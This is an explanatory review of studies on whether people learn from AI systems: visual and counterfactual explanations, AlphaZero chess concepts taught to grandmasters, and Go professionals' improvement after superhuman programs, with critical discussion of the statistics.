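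The models that judged the explanations scored the long style higher. They even rated explanations produced this way above the handwritten templates from the Island Game and merge-sort studies, although those templates had helped real people. When a language model proposed a method that fails on many circuits, the three judges gave it 8, 6 and 9 out of 10. The instructions may be partly to blame, since their criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail but not the effort a reader would need. The models also date from early 2025 or before. A newer model, or the same ones asked for three sentences, might have taught people better.

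### Showing people where to look

Explanations of pictures can be much shorter, because they only have to direct a person's attention. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) taught online workers to recognise five species of butterfly, three Chinese characters, or two retinal conditions and a healthy retina. Each learner guessed the labels of 20 images and saw the right answer after each guess. Some learners also saw a heatmap flash over the image. All the learners then labelled 20 new images without help.

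The table gives average scores on the new images, with about 40 people for each method and subject.

| | Random images | Random images, with heatmaps | Selected images | Selected images, with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retinas | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

Comparing the two columns for random images best shows the effect of the heatmaps, because the lessons were otherwise the same. The heatmaps added about 2 points for butterflies and 12 for the other subjects. Mac Aodha and colleagues report these averages without significance tests, but the direction is consistent.

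In the other two columns, an algorithm chose the teaching images. It assumes that a learner keeps a hypothesis until an image contradicts it, and selects images that should eliminate the worst hypotheses. The version with heatmaps also favours typical images and heatmaps that pick out a small area. This worked well for retinas but badly for Chinese characters, where the fourth image was unusually written and most learners got it wrong. The researchers suspect that this early confusion held learners back.

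The algorithm had used a neural network's features to decide which images looked alike. When the researchers replaced these with people's judgements of similarity and assessed the heatmaps by hand, the average for characters rose to 65.4%. Good teaching requires knowing how the task looks to the learner, and the network's features were a poor guide to that.

The researchers computed each of these heatmaps for the correct label, which users of a model don't normally know, regardless of the network's answer. The heatmaps therefore contained information about the truth as well as about the network. In Chen and colleagues' terms, they were not explanations computed from the model alone.

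A heatmap for a single species may cover most of the bird, which doesn't help much in telling it from a similar species. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, therefore looked for the part that distinguishes two species. Their network turns each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each describing one part of the picture. A program tries replacing each cell from a photograph of the first species with each cell from a photograph of the second, which makes 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps, and keeps the swap that most increases the network's confidence in the second species. The learner then sees both photographs with the two places marked. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, the marks fall on the beaks.

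The researchers tested this on 26 machine learning graduate students, who learned two species at a time from nine photographs and then identified the species in five more photographs from memory. Students saw an explanation only after choosing the wrong species. Their average accuracy was 78.8% with counterfactual explanations, 74.3% with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 71.1% when they were told only that they were wrong.

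The order is as expected, but the statistical support is weak. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, below the usual 95%, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51%. In a follow-up with nine people from outside machine learning, scores were 72.4% with counterfactual explanations and 61.7% without. That gap is larger, but nine people are too few for a firm conclusion.

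Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, report a much bigger effect. Their method combines three heatmaps by multiplying them at each point of the picture:

$$d = a(\text{species A}) \times \bar{a}(\text{species B}) \times a(\text{confidence})$$

Here $a$ is high where part of the picture contributes to the network's score, and $\bar{a}$ is high where it does not. The result $d$ is high where the picture suggests species A, does not suggest species B, and makes the network confident. The researchers darkened the rest of the picture, so learners saw mainly these places.

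In one experiment, people learned to distinguish two warblers that colour alone can't separate. Before the lesson, every learner answered "Don't know" to all the photographs. After studying ten pairs, those who had seen the differences highlighted identified 95% of new birds, compared with 77% for those who had seen the whole pictures and 60% for those who had seen random parts highlighted.

The score of 60% is a poor baseline because random highlighting can hide the features a learner needs. Compared with showing whole pictures, the explanations raised scores by 18 points. That is still a large gain, but it comes from one pair of species, and Wang and Vasconcelos give no significance test. The group with random highlights helps explain the gain, since it shows that darkening most of a picture isn't enough to teach people and that the network had to choose the right part.

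### Learning in passing

Outside experiments, people usually read a model's explanation to make a decision, and few read it as a lesson. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty found few references to learning among the goals that researchers set for explanations. If people learn from explanations at all, they will often do so incidentally.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learned about nutrition from a simulated AI that helped them make nutrition decisions. In one experiment, people saw a recommendation and an explanation before they decided. They made better decisions than people without help, but did not learn. The same happened in a second experiment, in which people made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the AI's. In a third, people saw the explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the answer from it.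 They made better decisions and also learned.

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people learned because they had to think about the explanation to use it. Similarly, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty cite education research in which people learned more by producing an explanation than by receiving one. It may therefore be best to hide the model's answer from someone who wants to learn from the model, whereas the usual assisted-decision tool shows the answer first and adds an explanation to support it.

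The wording of an explanation may matter too. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) showed participants cases of people who had been drinking. Each case gave the person's weight, gender, how full their stomach was, how many units of alcohol they had drunk and over how long. A control group learned only whether each person was over the legal limit. A second group also read a cause, for example that John was over the limit because he had drunk four units. A third read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units.

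*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) summarises Warren and colleagues' results on this task. People later judged new cases correctly 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% after neither. These differences are small, and the counterfactual group also had more information. Someone who reads that John is over the limit with four units and would be under it with three has in effect seen two cases instead of one. People may have learned more from the extra case than from its being phrased as an explanation.

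Kenny and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for people in such studies. They gave 14 models an invented version of the task, with meaningless names for the features, and measured what the models learned from each kind of explanation. For eight models, the three conditions ranked in the same order as they had for the human participants, and for 13 the order was at least positively correlated with the human one. This is modest evidence, because with only three conditions, half of all possible orders would give a positive correlation. In the 2025 trial, models' ratings of explanations failed to predict which ones would teach people, but measuring what models learn from the explanations may work better.

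### Teaching what somebody already knows

The explanations in these experiments mostly taught things that other people already knew. Players worked out how to win at noughts and crosses long ago, merge sort is a standard textbook algorithm, and halving the possibilities is a familiar way to find a fault. Birdwatchers can already tell the warblers apart, and retina specialists had labelled the retinal scans. In the drinking study, the "AI" was the Widmark equation, a known formula for blood alcohol.

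This makes practical sense because the experimenters need correct answers to mark the tests and pupils who don't yet have the skill. Several of the image researchers also wanted to transmit existing skills. Mac Aodha and colleagues, like Wang and Vasconcelos, hoped to train online workers to label pictures that would otherwise need an expert, so it didn't matter that the expert already knew the answer.

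The experiments therefore suggest that novices can learn something new from a model's explanation, at least when it is short and they have to use it. But a birdwatcher could have taught them the same thing, so the results are not evidence that a model can add to what people collectively know.

Lai and colleagues' tutorials on fake hotel reviews come closest to teaching people something new, because they tried to pass on patterns that a model had found and people had missed. Participants who then worked without the model beat guessing by only about 10 percentage points. Lai and colleagues also found that explanations from simple models helped people more than those from deep neural networks, even though the neural networks predicted better. Participants seem to have learned a little that was new, but far less than the models had.

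Most of these experiments could not show whether students can surpass the model that taught them. In the Island Game, the program already chose the best moves, so a student could at most match it. The Widmark equation was both the model students learned from and the standard for scoring their answers, so they could not outperform it either. In the bird studies, a student might in principle have beaten the network, but the researchers did not compare them on the same test. Goyal and colleagues' network had to choose among 200 species and was right 79.4% of the time, while the students chose between two.

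Researchers need pupils who are already among the best in the world to test whether an explanation can teach people something nobody knew before. This is why the chess experiment used so few grandmasters.

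## Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so its network might have contained nothing that a chess player would recognize. There would then have been little hope of teaching its ideas to people. Researchers therefore searched the network for familiar chess concepts before searching it for new ones.

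### Familiar concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network estimates how the game will end and gives each possible move a probability. The search uses these numbers to decide which continuations to explore, and builds a tree of moves and replies. AlphaZero then plays the move the search ranks highest. During training, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

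McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, started with human concepts that a computer can calculate from a position. Many came from the chess engine Stockfish 8, which scores positions on such things as the safety of the king and how freely the pieces can move. The researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a piece is pinned. For each concept they trained a probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. If $z(x)$ is the list of 16,384 numbers that describes the activity in one layer of the network for position $x$, the probe estimates the concept $c$ as

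$$c(x) \approx w \cdot z(x) + b,$$

with a penalty that keeps most of the weights in $w$ at or near zero. If such a simple formula works on new positions, the layer contains information about the concept in a form that is easy to read. The researchers did this for every layer and for many stages of training.

The probes found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps, probes from about the tenth layer on accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Others could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network must look at least one move ahead before the search begins. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from piece counts alone, the weights ended up close to the piece values that beginners learn. The network did not match human ideas everywhere,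 and the probes did badly on several concepts involving pawns.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, gave some independent support. Before seeing the other results, he read games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from step 16,000 had a crude sense of what pieces are worth, and that the main difference between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in understanding king safety. The researchers' measurements gave roughly the same order, with the value of pieces first and king safety later.

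McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may succeed by detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept. A probe also can't find a concept that nobody has named, the same problem that TCAV had in the debugging studies. They therefore split each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without human labels. Some of the patterns made sense, such as one in an early layer that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. But they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers, where one would expect the more sophisticated ideas. They end the paper by asking whether people can go beyond finding human knowledge and "learn something new".

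### From lines of play to a vector

Several of the same researchers then took up that question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), first released as a preprint in 2023. They looked for machine-unique knowledge in the form of concepts that explain a plan spanning several moves, not just a feature of a single position.

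The researchers began with positions where new ideas seemed likely. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 61% against the weaker. They then picked positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' networks disagreed about the best move, because any difference between the versions must come from something AlphaZero learned late in training.

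For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a chosen line of play and many rejected ones. If a concept lies behind the choice, the vector $v$ that represents it should give a higher score to the chosen line than to the rejected lines, and it should do so at every step along the way. Many vectors might, so the researchers look for the sparsest, meaning roughly the one that uses the fewest units:

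$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z^{+}_{t} \;\ge\; v \cdot z^{-}_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here $z^{+}_{t}$ is the layer's activity after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z^{-}_{t,j}$ is its activity at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at step $j$. $T$ is the length of the line, and $\tilde{T} = T - 5$, so that every rejected line runs for at least a few moves. The norm $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would satisfy all these conditions, so a program also has to enforce a minimum gap between the two scores.

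Suppose a layer had only three units, and their activity was (2, 5, 1) after the first move of the chosen line and (3, 6, 1) after the second. On a rejected line, it was (4, 3, 1) and then (3, 4, 2). The vector (0, 1, 0) uses only the second unit. It scores the chosen line 5 and 6 and the rejected line 3 and 4, so it meets the conditions. The vector (−1, 1, −1) also meets them, but it uses all three units when one is enough.

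The real layers are much larger, with 16,384 units, and a vector only has to fit a few lines of play. A program can therefore nearly always find one that fits, whether or not it corresponds to anything general in AlphaZero's play. Many of the candidates would apply only to the position they came from. The evidence that a vector is a concept therefore has to come from the next step, in which the researchers discarded most of the candidates.

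### Two filters

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers collected prototypes, meaning other positions where the same vector also scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing the latest training checkpoint that agreed with the finished network about the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This student could already play chess but did not seem to have learned the concept. They trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on others held out from training.

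Almost any lesson from a much stronger player might help, so for comparison the researchers also trained pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Pupils trained on a concept's prototypes improved faster on new examples of that concept than pupils trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level on the concept that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 further training steps of self-play.

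The pupils taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than the pupils trained on them. So the prototypes seem to be good chess lessons in general, with only part of their benefit specific to the concept. The same may be true of the grandmasters' lessons, which used the same kind of material.

This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tests whether the remaining ones are new to people, which is much harder to decide. A chess player can describe almost any idea in familiar terms, such as a sacrifice or a long-term weakness, even when nobody has used it in that kind of position before. So Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, as represented in AlphaZero's network, rather than relying on descriptions.

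They first checked for a difference between the sets of games. They ran 17,184 positions from each set through the network and calculated the rank of the resulting activity, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe it. They informally treated rank as a stand-in for the number of concepts.

| | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Board positions as input | 730 | 728 |
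| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games needed more directions than human games in the two layers where the researchers searched for concepts, about 5% more in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, which helps choose moves. The extra directions don't come from greater variety in the raw positions, because those from AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank. They may still come from something other than superior knowledge. AlphaZero's network trained only on its own games, so it may make finer distinctions among positions like those than among positions from human play.

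To score a single concept, the researchers tried to rebuild its vector $v$ from $k$ of the main directions in each set of games, $u^{h}_{i}$ for the human games and $u^{a}_{i}$ for AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u^{h}_{i}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u^{a}_{i}\Big\rVert^2$$

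They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every value of $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. At these rates, about 24 of every 1,000 candidate vectors would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A positive score means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits human games. Grandmasters may already know the idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or may avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game against a person. Their opinion of the puzzles is probably better evidence of novelty than the score.

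### A bishop that takes two moves

In one puzzle, White has a bishop to develop on move nine. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5. Black's expected reply is to push a pawn to h6, attacking the bishop, which then retreats to e3.

White's bishop is now where the grandmaster wanted it, and it is Black's turn, as it would have been after the grandmaster's move. The only difference is that Black has made an extra pawn move. An extra move usually helps in chess, but this one weakens the squares around Black's king. Provoking a weakness like this is an old idea, but AlphaZero's use of it surprised the researchers.

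A few moves later, White's queen captures a pawn in the centre, and Black moves a knight so that a bishop attacks the queen. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White has no immediate checkmate to justify this and goes on developing pieces. White stands better, but would be lost if Black's pawn were not on h6.

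In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move at move 21. Later in the line, White offers a pawn beside their own king, which players learn not to do. The grandmaster, who had missed both ideas, called the queen move "useful" but said the pawn advance it prepares is "not natural". Other comments on the puzzles included "something new" and "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

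The two puzzles share a concept that is hard to describe. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of pieces, but they warn that this may not capture it. Their description of a concept from another puzzle, "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", could apply to a great deal of good chess. They also calculated how the first concept relates to concepts people have already labelled, and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links suggest the sort of position in which the concept matters, but a player couldn't use them to choose a move.

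It is also possible that the first puzzle depends more on calculation than on a concept. Whether White can give up the queen depends on a single pawn, and AlphaZero's search could examine the consequences as no person can. The researchers distinguish superhuman knowledge from computing power, but their method starts from lines that a search has chosen, so it can pick up both. A player might learn from this puzzle to consider provoking a weakness first, but still have no way of knowing when the sacrifice works.

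### Four grandmasters

The researchers recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title and in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Citing Vygotsky, they reasoned that only people already at the edge of current human knowledge could learn ideas beyond it.

The study had three phases. In the first, each player tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles. In the second, the player saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the lines its search had produced. In the third, the player worked on new puzzles for the same concepts, without help. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

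Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The paper's total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player apparently counts the first set twice, because the players saw it again in the second phase, so each player would have seen 24 to 32 different puzzles. No two players had the same concepts, because the researchers wanted to try as many as they could.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Extra puzzles solved |
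|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

All four players improved, solving 24 of 51 puzzles in total, up from 13 of 52. The paper's table gives the fourth player's final score as 7 out of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points it also reports fits 7 out of 16 (44%). Either way, this player solved one more puzzle than before. The first player accounts for nearly half of the total improvement and started from zero, so could not have got worse.

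The players did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. On the concept behind the bishop puzzle, one player went from none out of four to two out of four. If the teaching had made no difference and gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

The paper reports stronger statistics, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The average is correct (11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts), but the standard error looks too small. For eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but with a p-value of 0.02 at best. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

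### What the players may have learned

Even if the improvement is real, it is hard to tell what caused it, because there was no control group that solved the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions to the first. Players may have done better on the second set because they were used to the format, or because the puzzles happened to be easier. Assigning the puzzles at random prevents the researchers from putting the easy ones last, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one or two easy ones can still make a large difference.

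The players may have learned something other than the concepts. Seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move is wrong teaches a player to distrust the natural move in the next dozen. The researchers raise this possibility but argue that a reminder to look for non-obvious ideas should affect top players less than weaker ones, because top players look for such ideas all the time. That is reasonable, but after the second phase all four players knew that the puzzles came from AlphaZero's stranger games. Without knowing that, a player has no particular reason to reject a healthy developing move.

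The researchers had already solved this problem for the student networks by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison would work with people. One group of players would study AlphaZero's solutions for the concepts in the test, and another would study its solutions for different concepts. If both groups improved equally, they would have learned how AlphaZero tends to play, and the specific concepts would have added nothing. The student networks' results suggest that some of the improvement would come from studying AlphaZero's play in general.

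Another problem is that the scoring gives a grandmaster no credit for a different move that is as good as AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's choice between such moves can be arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the trained networks gave about 90% of their probability to a knight move called the Berlin defence, and the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. There is no major difference between the replies in chess theory, but either one would be marked wrong if the other were the answer key.

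Opening moves are probably an extreme case, because several of them are often equally good. In the grandmasters' puzzles, some of AlphaZero's moves were clearly better than the alternatives, and in one puzzle it found the only plan that kept White's advantage. AlphaZero is also so much stronger than any person that agreeing with it more often is usually a sign of better chess. But the study measured how well players could predict AlphaZero's moves, which in Chen and colleagues' terms is learning $g$, the model's answers. It did not measure whether they won more games or remembered the ideas a month later. Because a perfect score meant complete agreement with AlphaZero, the study could not have shown that a player had surpassed it.

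The players also never received an explanation in words. They saw AlphaZero's moves and the continuations behind them, but the researchers did not tell them which puzzles belonged together or what idea those puzzles shared. Schut and colleagues gave no written descriptions because these might have been wrong, and because chess players are used to learning a theme by solving puzzles about it. Any chess engine can show a line of play, so interpretability contributed only the choice of puzzles. The researchers also had a simpler way to choose them, which was to take positions where a strong and a slightly weaker AlphaZero disagree. They did not test whether puzzles chosen that way would have taught the grandmasters just as much.

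The results only modestly support using a network in place of a person to test whether a concept can be taught. Every concept in the study had passed the first filter, meaning that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, but the grandmasters showed no gain on five of the 13. With so few puzzles, some of those failures may be due to chance. In other cases, a network may be able to learn the concept from a set of prototypes when a person can't.

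The study does provide some evidence that even the best players in the world learned from AlphaZero. They missed its move in three out of four puzzles before the second phase and in about half afterwards, and several said that the ideas were new to them. A human expert could have taught the lessons in the earlier experiments, but it is hard to think of a person who could have taught these.

Other researchers can't repeat the whole study, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. Nor can they reanalyse the players' answers, which the original team withheld for privacy. But the puzzles are public, so researchers could run a controlled version of the human experiment without AlphaZero. They would need strong players with time to spare, who may be hard to recruit. They could also try the extraction method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design that still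 competes at the top level of computer chess. Some newer chess networks play at grandmaster level without an explicit search, so researchers would need another source of rejected lines to apply the method to them.

### New words, and models that teach

Schut and colleagues suggest letting players test their own moves against AlphaZero. A grandmaster who preferred the bishop on e3, for example, could play that move and see how AlphaZero responds. In the study, players saw why AlphaZero's move worked but not necessarily why their own did not. The researchers also think players might learn more with unlimited time, since the study was limited to a fixed number of hours.

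Neither change would give the concepts names. Because people have words for a pin or a fork, a coach can point one out in a new position, and two players can argue about whether it is there. The closest thing to a name for AlphaZero's concepts is a list of weights on units in layer 19. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, argued in 2025 that people can't understand AI with their existing vocabulary, and proposed new words. Kim and colleagues describe the method as adding a word to a language model's vocabulary for a concept that differs slightly from the nearest human one. For example, the word might stand for what the model treats as a good answer, which may not be what people would call good. A user can then talk to the model about the concept or ask for an answer that has more of it.

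People would have to learn the meaning of a new word from examples and conversation, as children learn most of their words, so the word is only useful if that teaching works. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess tutor, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model, that players could question about a new concept such as "super_chess_37". In the grandmaster study, by contrast, the researchers chose the puzzles in advance, and a player who didn't understand a solution could not ask about it.

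The chess tutor is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't test one. AlphaZero has no language, so someone would first have to build a model that plays at its level and can also talk about chess. Even then, its explanations might not be good. Kim and colleagues note that models have little insight into why they do some things well and others badly, and compare them to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't state its rules. They think a learner's questions might help draw out the explanation. A fluent tutor could also invent a neat principle that its moves don't follow, and a player would have trouble noticing because they don't know the concept yet.

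They do propose a test that would suit the AlphaZero concepts better than matching moves. If $f$ gives the value of a machine's concept for any case, a person who has learned the concept should be able to predict $f$ for new cases. For AlphaZero, researchers could calculate $f$ from the concept's vector. They could show a grandmaster new positions, some of them prototypes of the concept and others prototypes of different concepts, and ask which are which. A player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would do no better than chance, because all the positions would call for surprising moves.

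Experiments with human learners are expensive and hard to repeat, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as the learners while developing a tutor. But different things may be difficult for a language model than for a person, as was apparently the case with an earlier version of AlphaZero. When nobody can calculate the concept directly, Kim and colleagues would look at results, such as whether a player's Elo rating rises. Using ratings would avoid treating AlphaZero's move as the only right answer, but a grandmaster's rating changes slowly and depends on the opponents' preparation as well as the player's own.

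## Go and chess players since superhuman programs, and a laboratory test of transmission

Four grandmasters are too few to show how much people learn from a superhuman program. Go provides a much larger sample, because professionals have trained with such programs since 2017 and records of professional games go back centuries.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo had trained partly on human games and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its surprising move 37. Even if the move reflects knowledge that people lacked, it doesn't show that anyone gained that knowledge, because a player who remembers the move still has to know when to play one like it.

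### Grading moves with a program

Nobody can work out the best move in most Go positions, so researchers let a superhuman program judge. Let $S$ be the position, $a^{H}$ the player's move and $a^{AI}$ the move the program would have made. If $V$ is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after a move, the gap is

$$\Delta = V(S, a^{AI}) - V(S, a^{H}).$$

For example, if the program gives the player a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49% after the player's, the gap is 3 percentage points. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) found an average gap of 3.5 points in 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. The gap was smaller in a known case of cheating. A 13-year-old professional admitted using a program during an online match, and her average gap was 1.0 points in that match, compared with 2.35 in her 51 others.

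These grades may overstate improvement because players train with the same programs that grade them. Leela Zero, an open-source program, graded the moves in several of these studies, and South Korea's national team used it for practice. If Leela Zero rates a traditional move too low, players who give up the move because of that rating will get better grades without playing any better. Game results can't show whether players have improved overall either, because every game between two people still has one winner and one loser, however much both have improved.

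Shin, Kim and Kim tried to validate the measure by comparing winners, whose average gap was 3.43 points, with losers, whose average gap was 3.88. But the difference is close to simple arithmetic. A loser's chance of winning has to fall from about 50% to zero, so the loser's gaps must add up to more than the winner's by roughly that amount. The comparison shows that the program can identify which player is winning, but it is little evidence that the program is right about a particular opening.

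Leela Zero is much stronger than any person, so it is probably right in most disagreements, and faults like KataGo's blind spot for rings seldom matter in ordinary games. A fall in the gap is therefore decent evidence of better play, though the exact size of the fall is less reliable. Neither this measure nor the scoring in the grandmaster study can show that a person has surpassed the program.

### Seventy years of professional Go

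*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It found that move quality, adjusted for differences between players, changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

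They also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the records. This move tends to come later as the records grow, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier. Novel moves had previously been about 0.61 points worse than familiar ones. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

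Players might have managed all this by memorising what the programs play, so the researchers ran several tests:

- About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's first choice. The other 60% improved in a similar way.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although 99% of games had left every recorded sequence by move 21.
- Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's choices, which would have taken them out of a memorised sequence.
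- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before the new era. If people had been repeating the programs' games, their moves would no longer have counted as novel, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players were reciting whole games, but they are less good at detecting players who memorise parts of games. Go players learn standard sequences for a corner, called *joseki*. Someone who has memorised 20 of them can fill the board's four corners in 160,000 ways, and most of the resulting positions will not be in the records. A move that KataGo ranks second may also be another program's first choice, so excluding KataGo's top-ranked moves doesn't remove all the copying.

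Professionals did copy a lot in the corners. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the first eight alternating moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The pattern that became most popular in the AI era had almost never appeared before 2017, and its share soon reached 18.7%. The combined share of the four most common patterns, which had been 8–13% for years, rose to as much as 37%. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

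Players also began to spend less time on these moves and more on later stages of the game, as one would expect if they had prepared the corners at home. So whole games became more novel even though their parts became more uniform. Players also improved on moves other than the programs' favourites, which suggests that they learned something more general, but nobody has measured how much of the total improvement this accounts for.

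### Published games and tools for analysis

AlphaGo's published games, including 50 self-play games that DeepMind released in May 2017, showed players only its moves. Leela Zero, released on 25 October 2017, was far more useful for study. With add-on tools such as Lizzie, it displayed several candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation. A player who disagreed could try another move and see how Leela Zero would exploit it.

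If players learn mainly by imitating a stronger player, AlphaGo's games should already have helped them, but if they need something closer to reasons, they should have improved only once tools such as Leela Zero were available. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, found that the gap between Korean professionals and AI barely changed from AlphaGo's victory to the release of Leela Zero, and then fell markedly, as the second account predicts. Players improved only in their first 50 moves, with no visible improvement in moves 51 to 140.

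The same researchers used military service as a natural experiment. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Players in the army could enter at most one tournament a month, and had neither the time nor the computers to study with the new programs. Those who went without access for at least six months showed no clear improvement, while players outside the army got better. In the 2020 version of the work, Shin and colleagues estimated how much more the gap shrank for players with access:

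| Period | Extra reduction in the gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero | 0.08 points | 0.13 |
| After Leela Zero | 0.28 points | 0.09 |

They also checked players who served in 2015, before any of these programs existed, and found no sign that army service itself had made their moves worse. This is the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement, because it doesn't depend on timing alone.

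It is weaker evidence that the tools mattered more than the published games. The first estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could have been as large as the second. Besides the software, soldiers missed their rivals' discussions of the new moves and the games in which they played them against each other. A player could have learned a good deal from those without using Leela Zero. The 2015 check doesn't rule this out, because there was less to miss then.

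Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, date the change earlier, to February 2017, when an update gave an earlier program, Leela, the kind of learning that AlphaGo used. They graded the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played from 2015 to 2019. Before the update, professionals' moves were on average 2.47 points worse than Leela Zero's. Afterwards, the average gap was 0.76 points smaller, a drop of about 30%. But they also estimated that the gain was only 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the update and grew by about 0.12 points each quarter, so most of it came after October 2017. The two research groups therefore disagree less than their starting dates suggest.

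Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Choi and colleagues had no record of who used the programs, so older players may have used them less or benefited less from them. The younger players' share of moves matching Leela Zero's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than the older players' share. The difference was 2.5 points for its top three choices and 1.8 for its top five. Some of the younger players' extra progress therefore came from playing the program's first choice instead of its second to fifth. That looks more like copying than a better general understanding of Go, which should also have led them to replace moves outside the top five.

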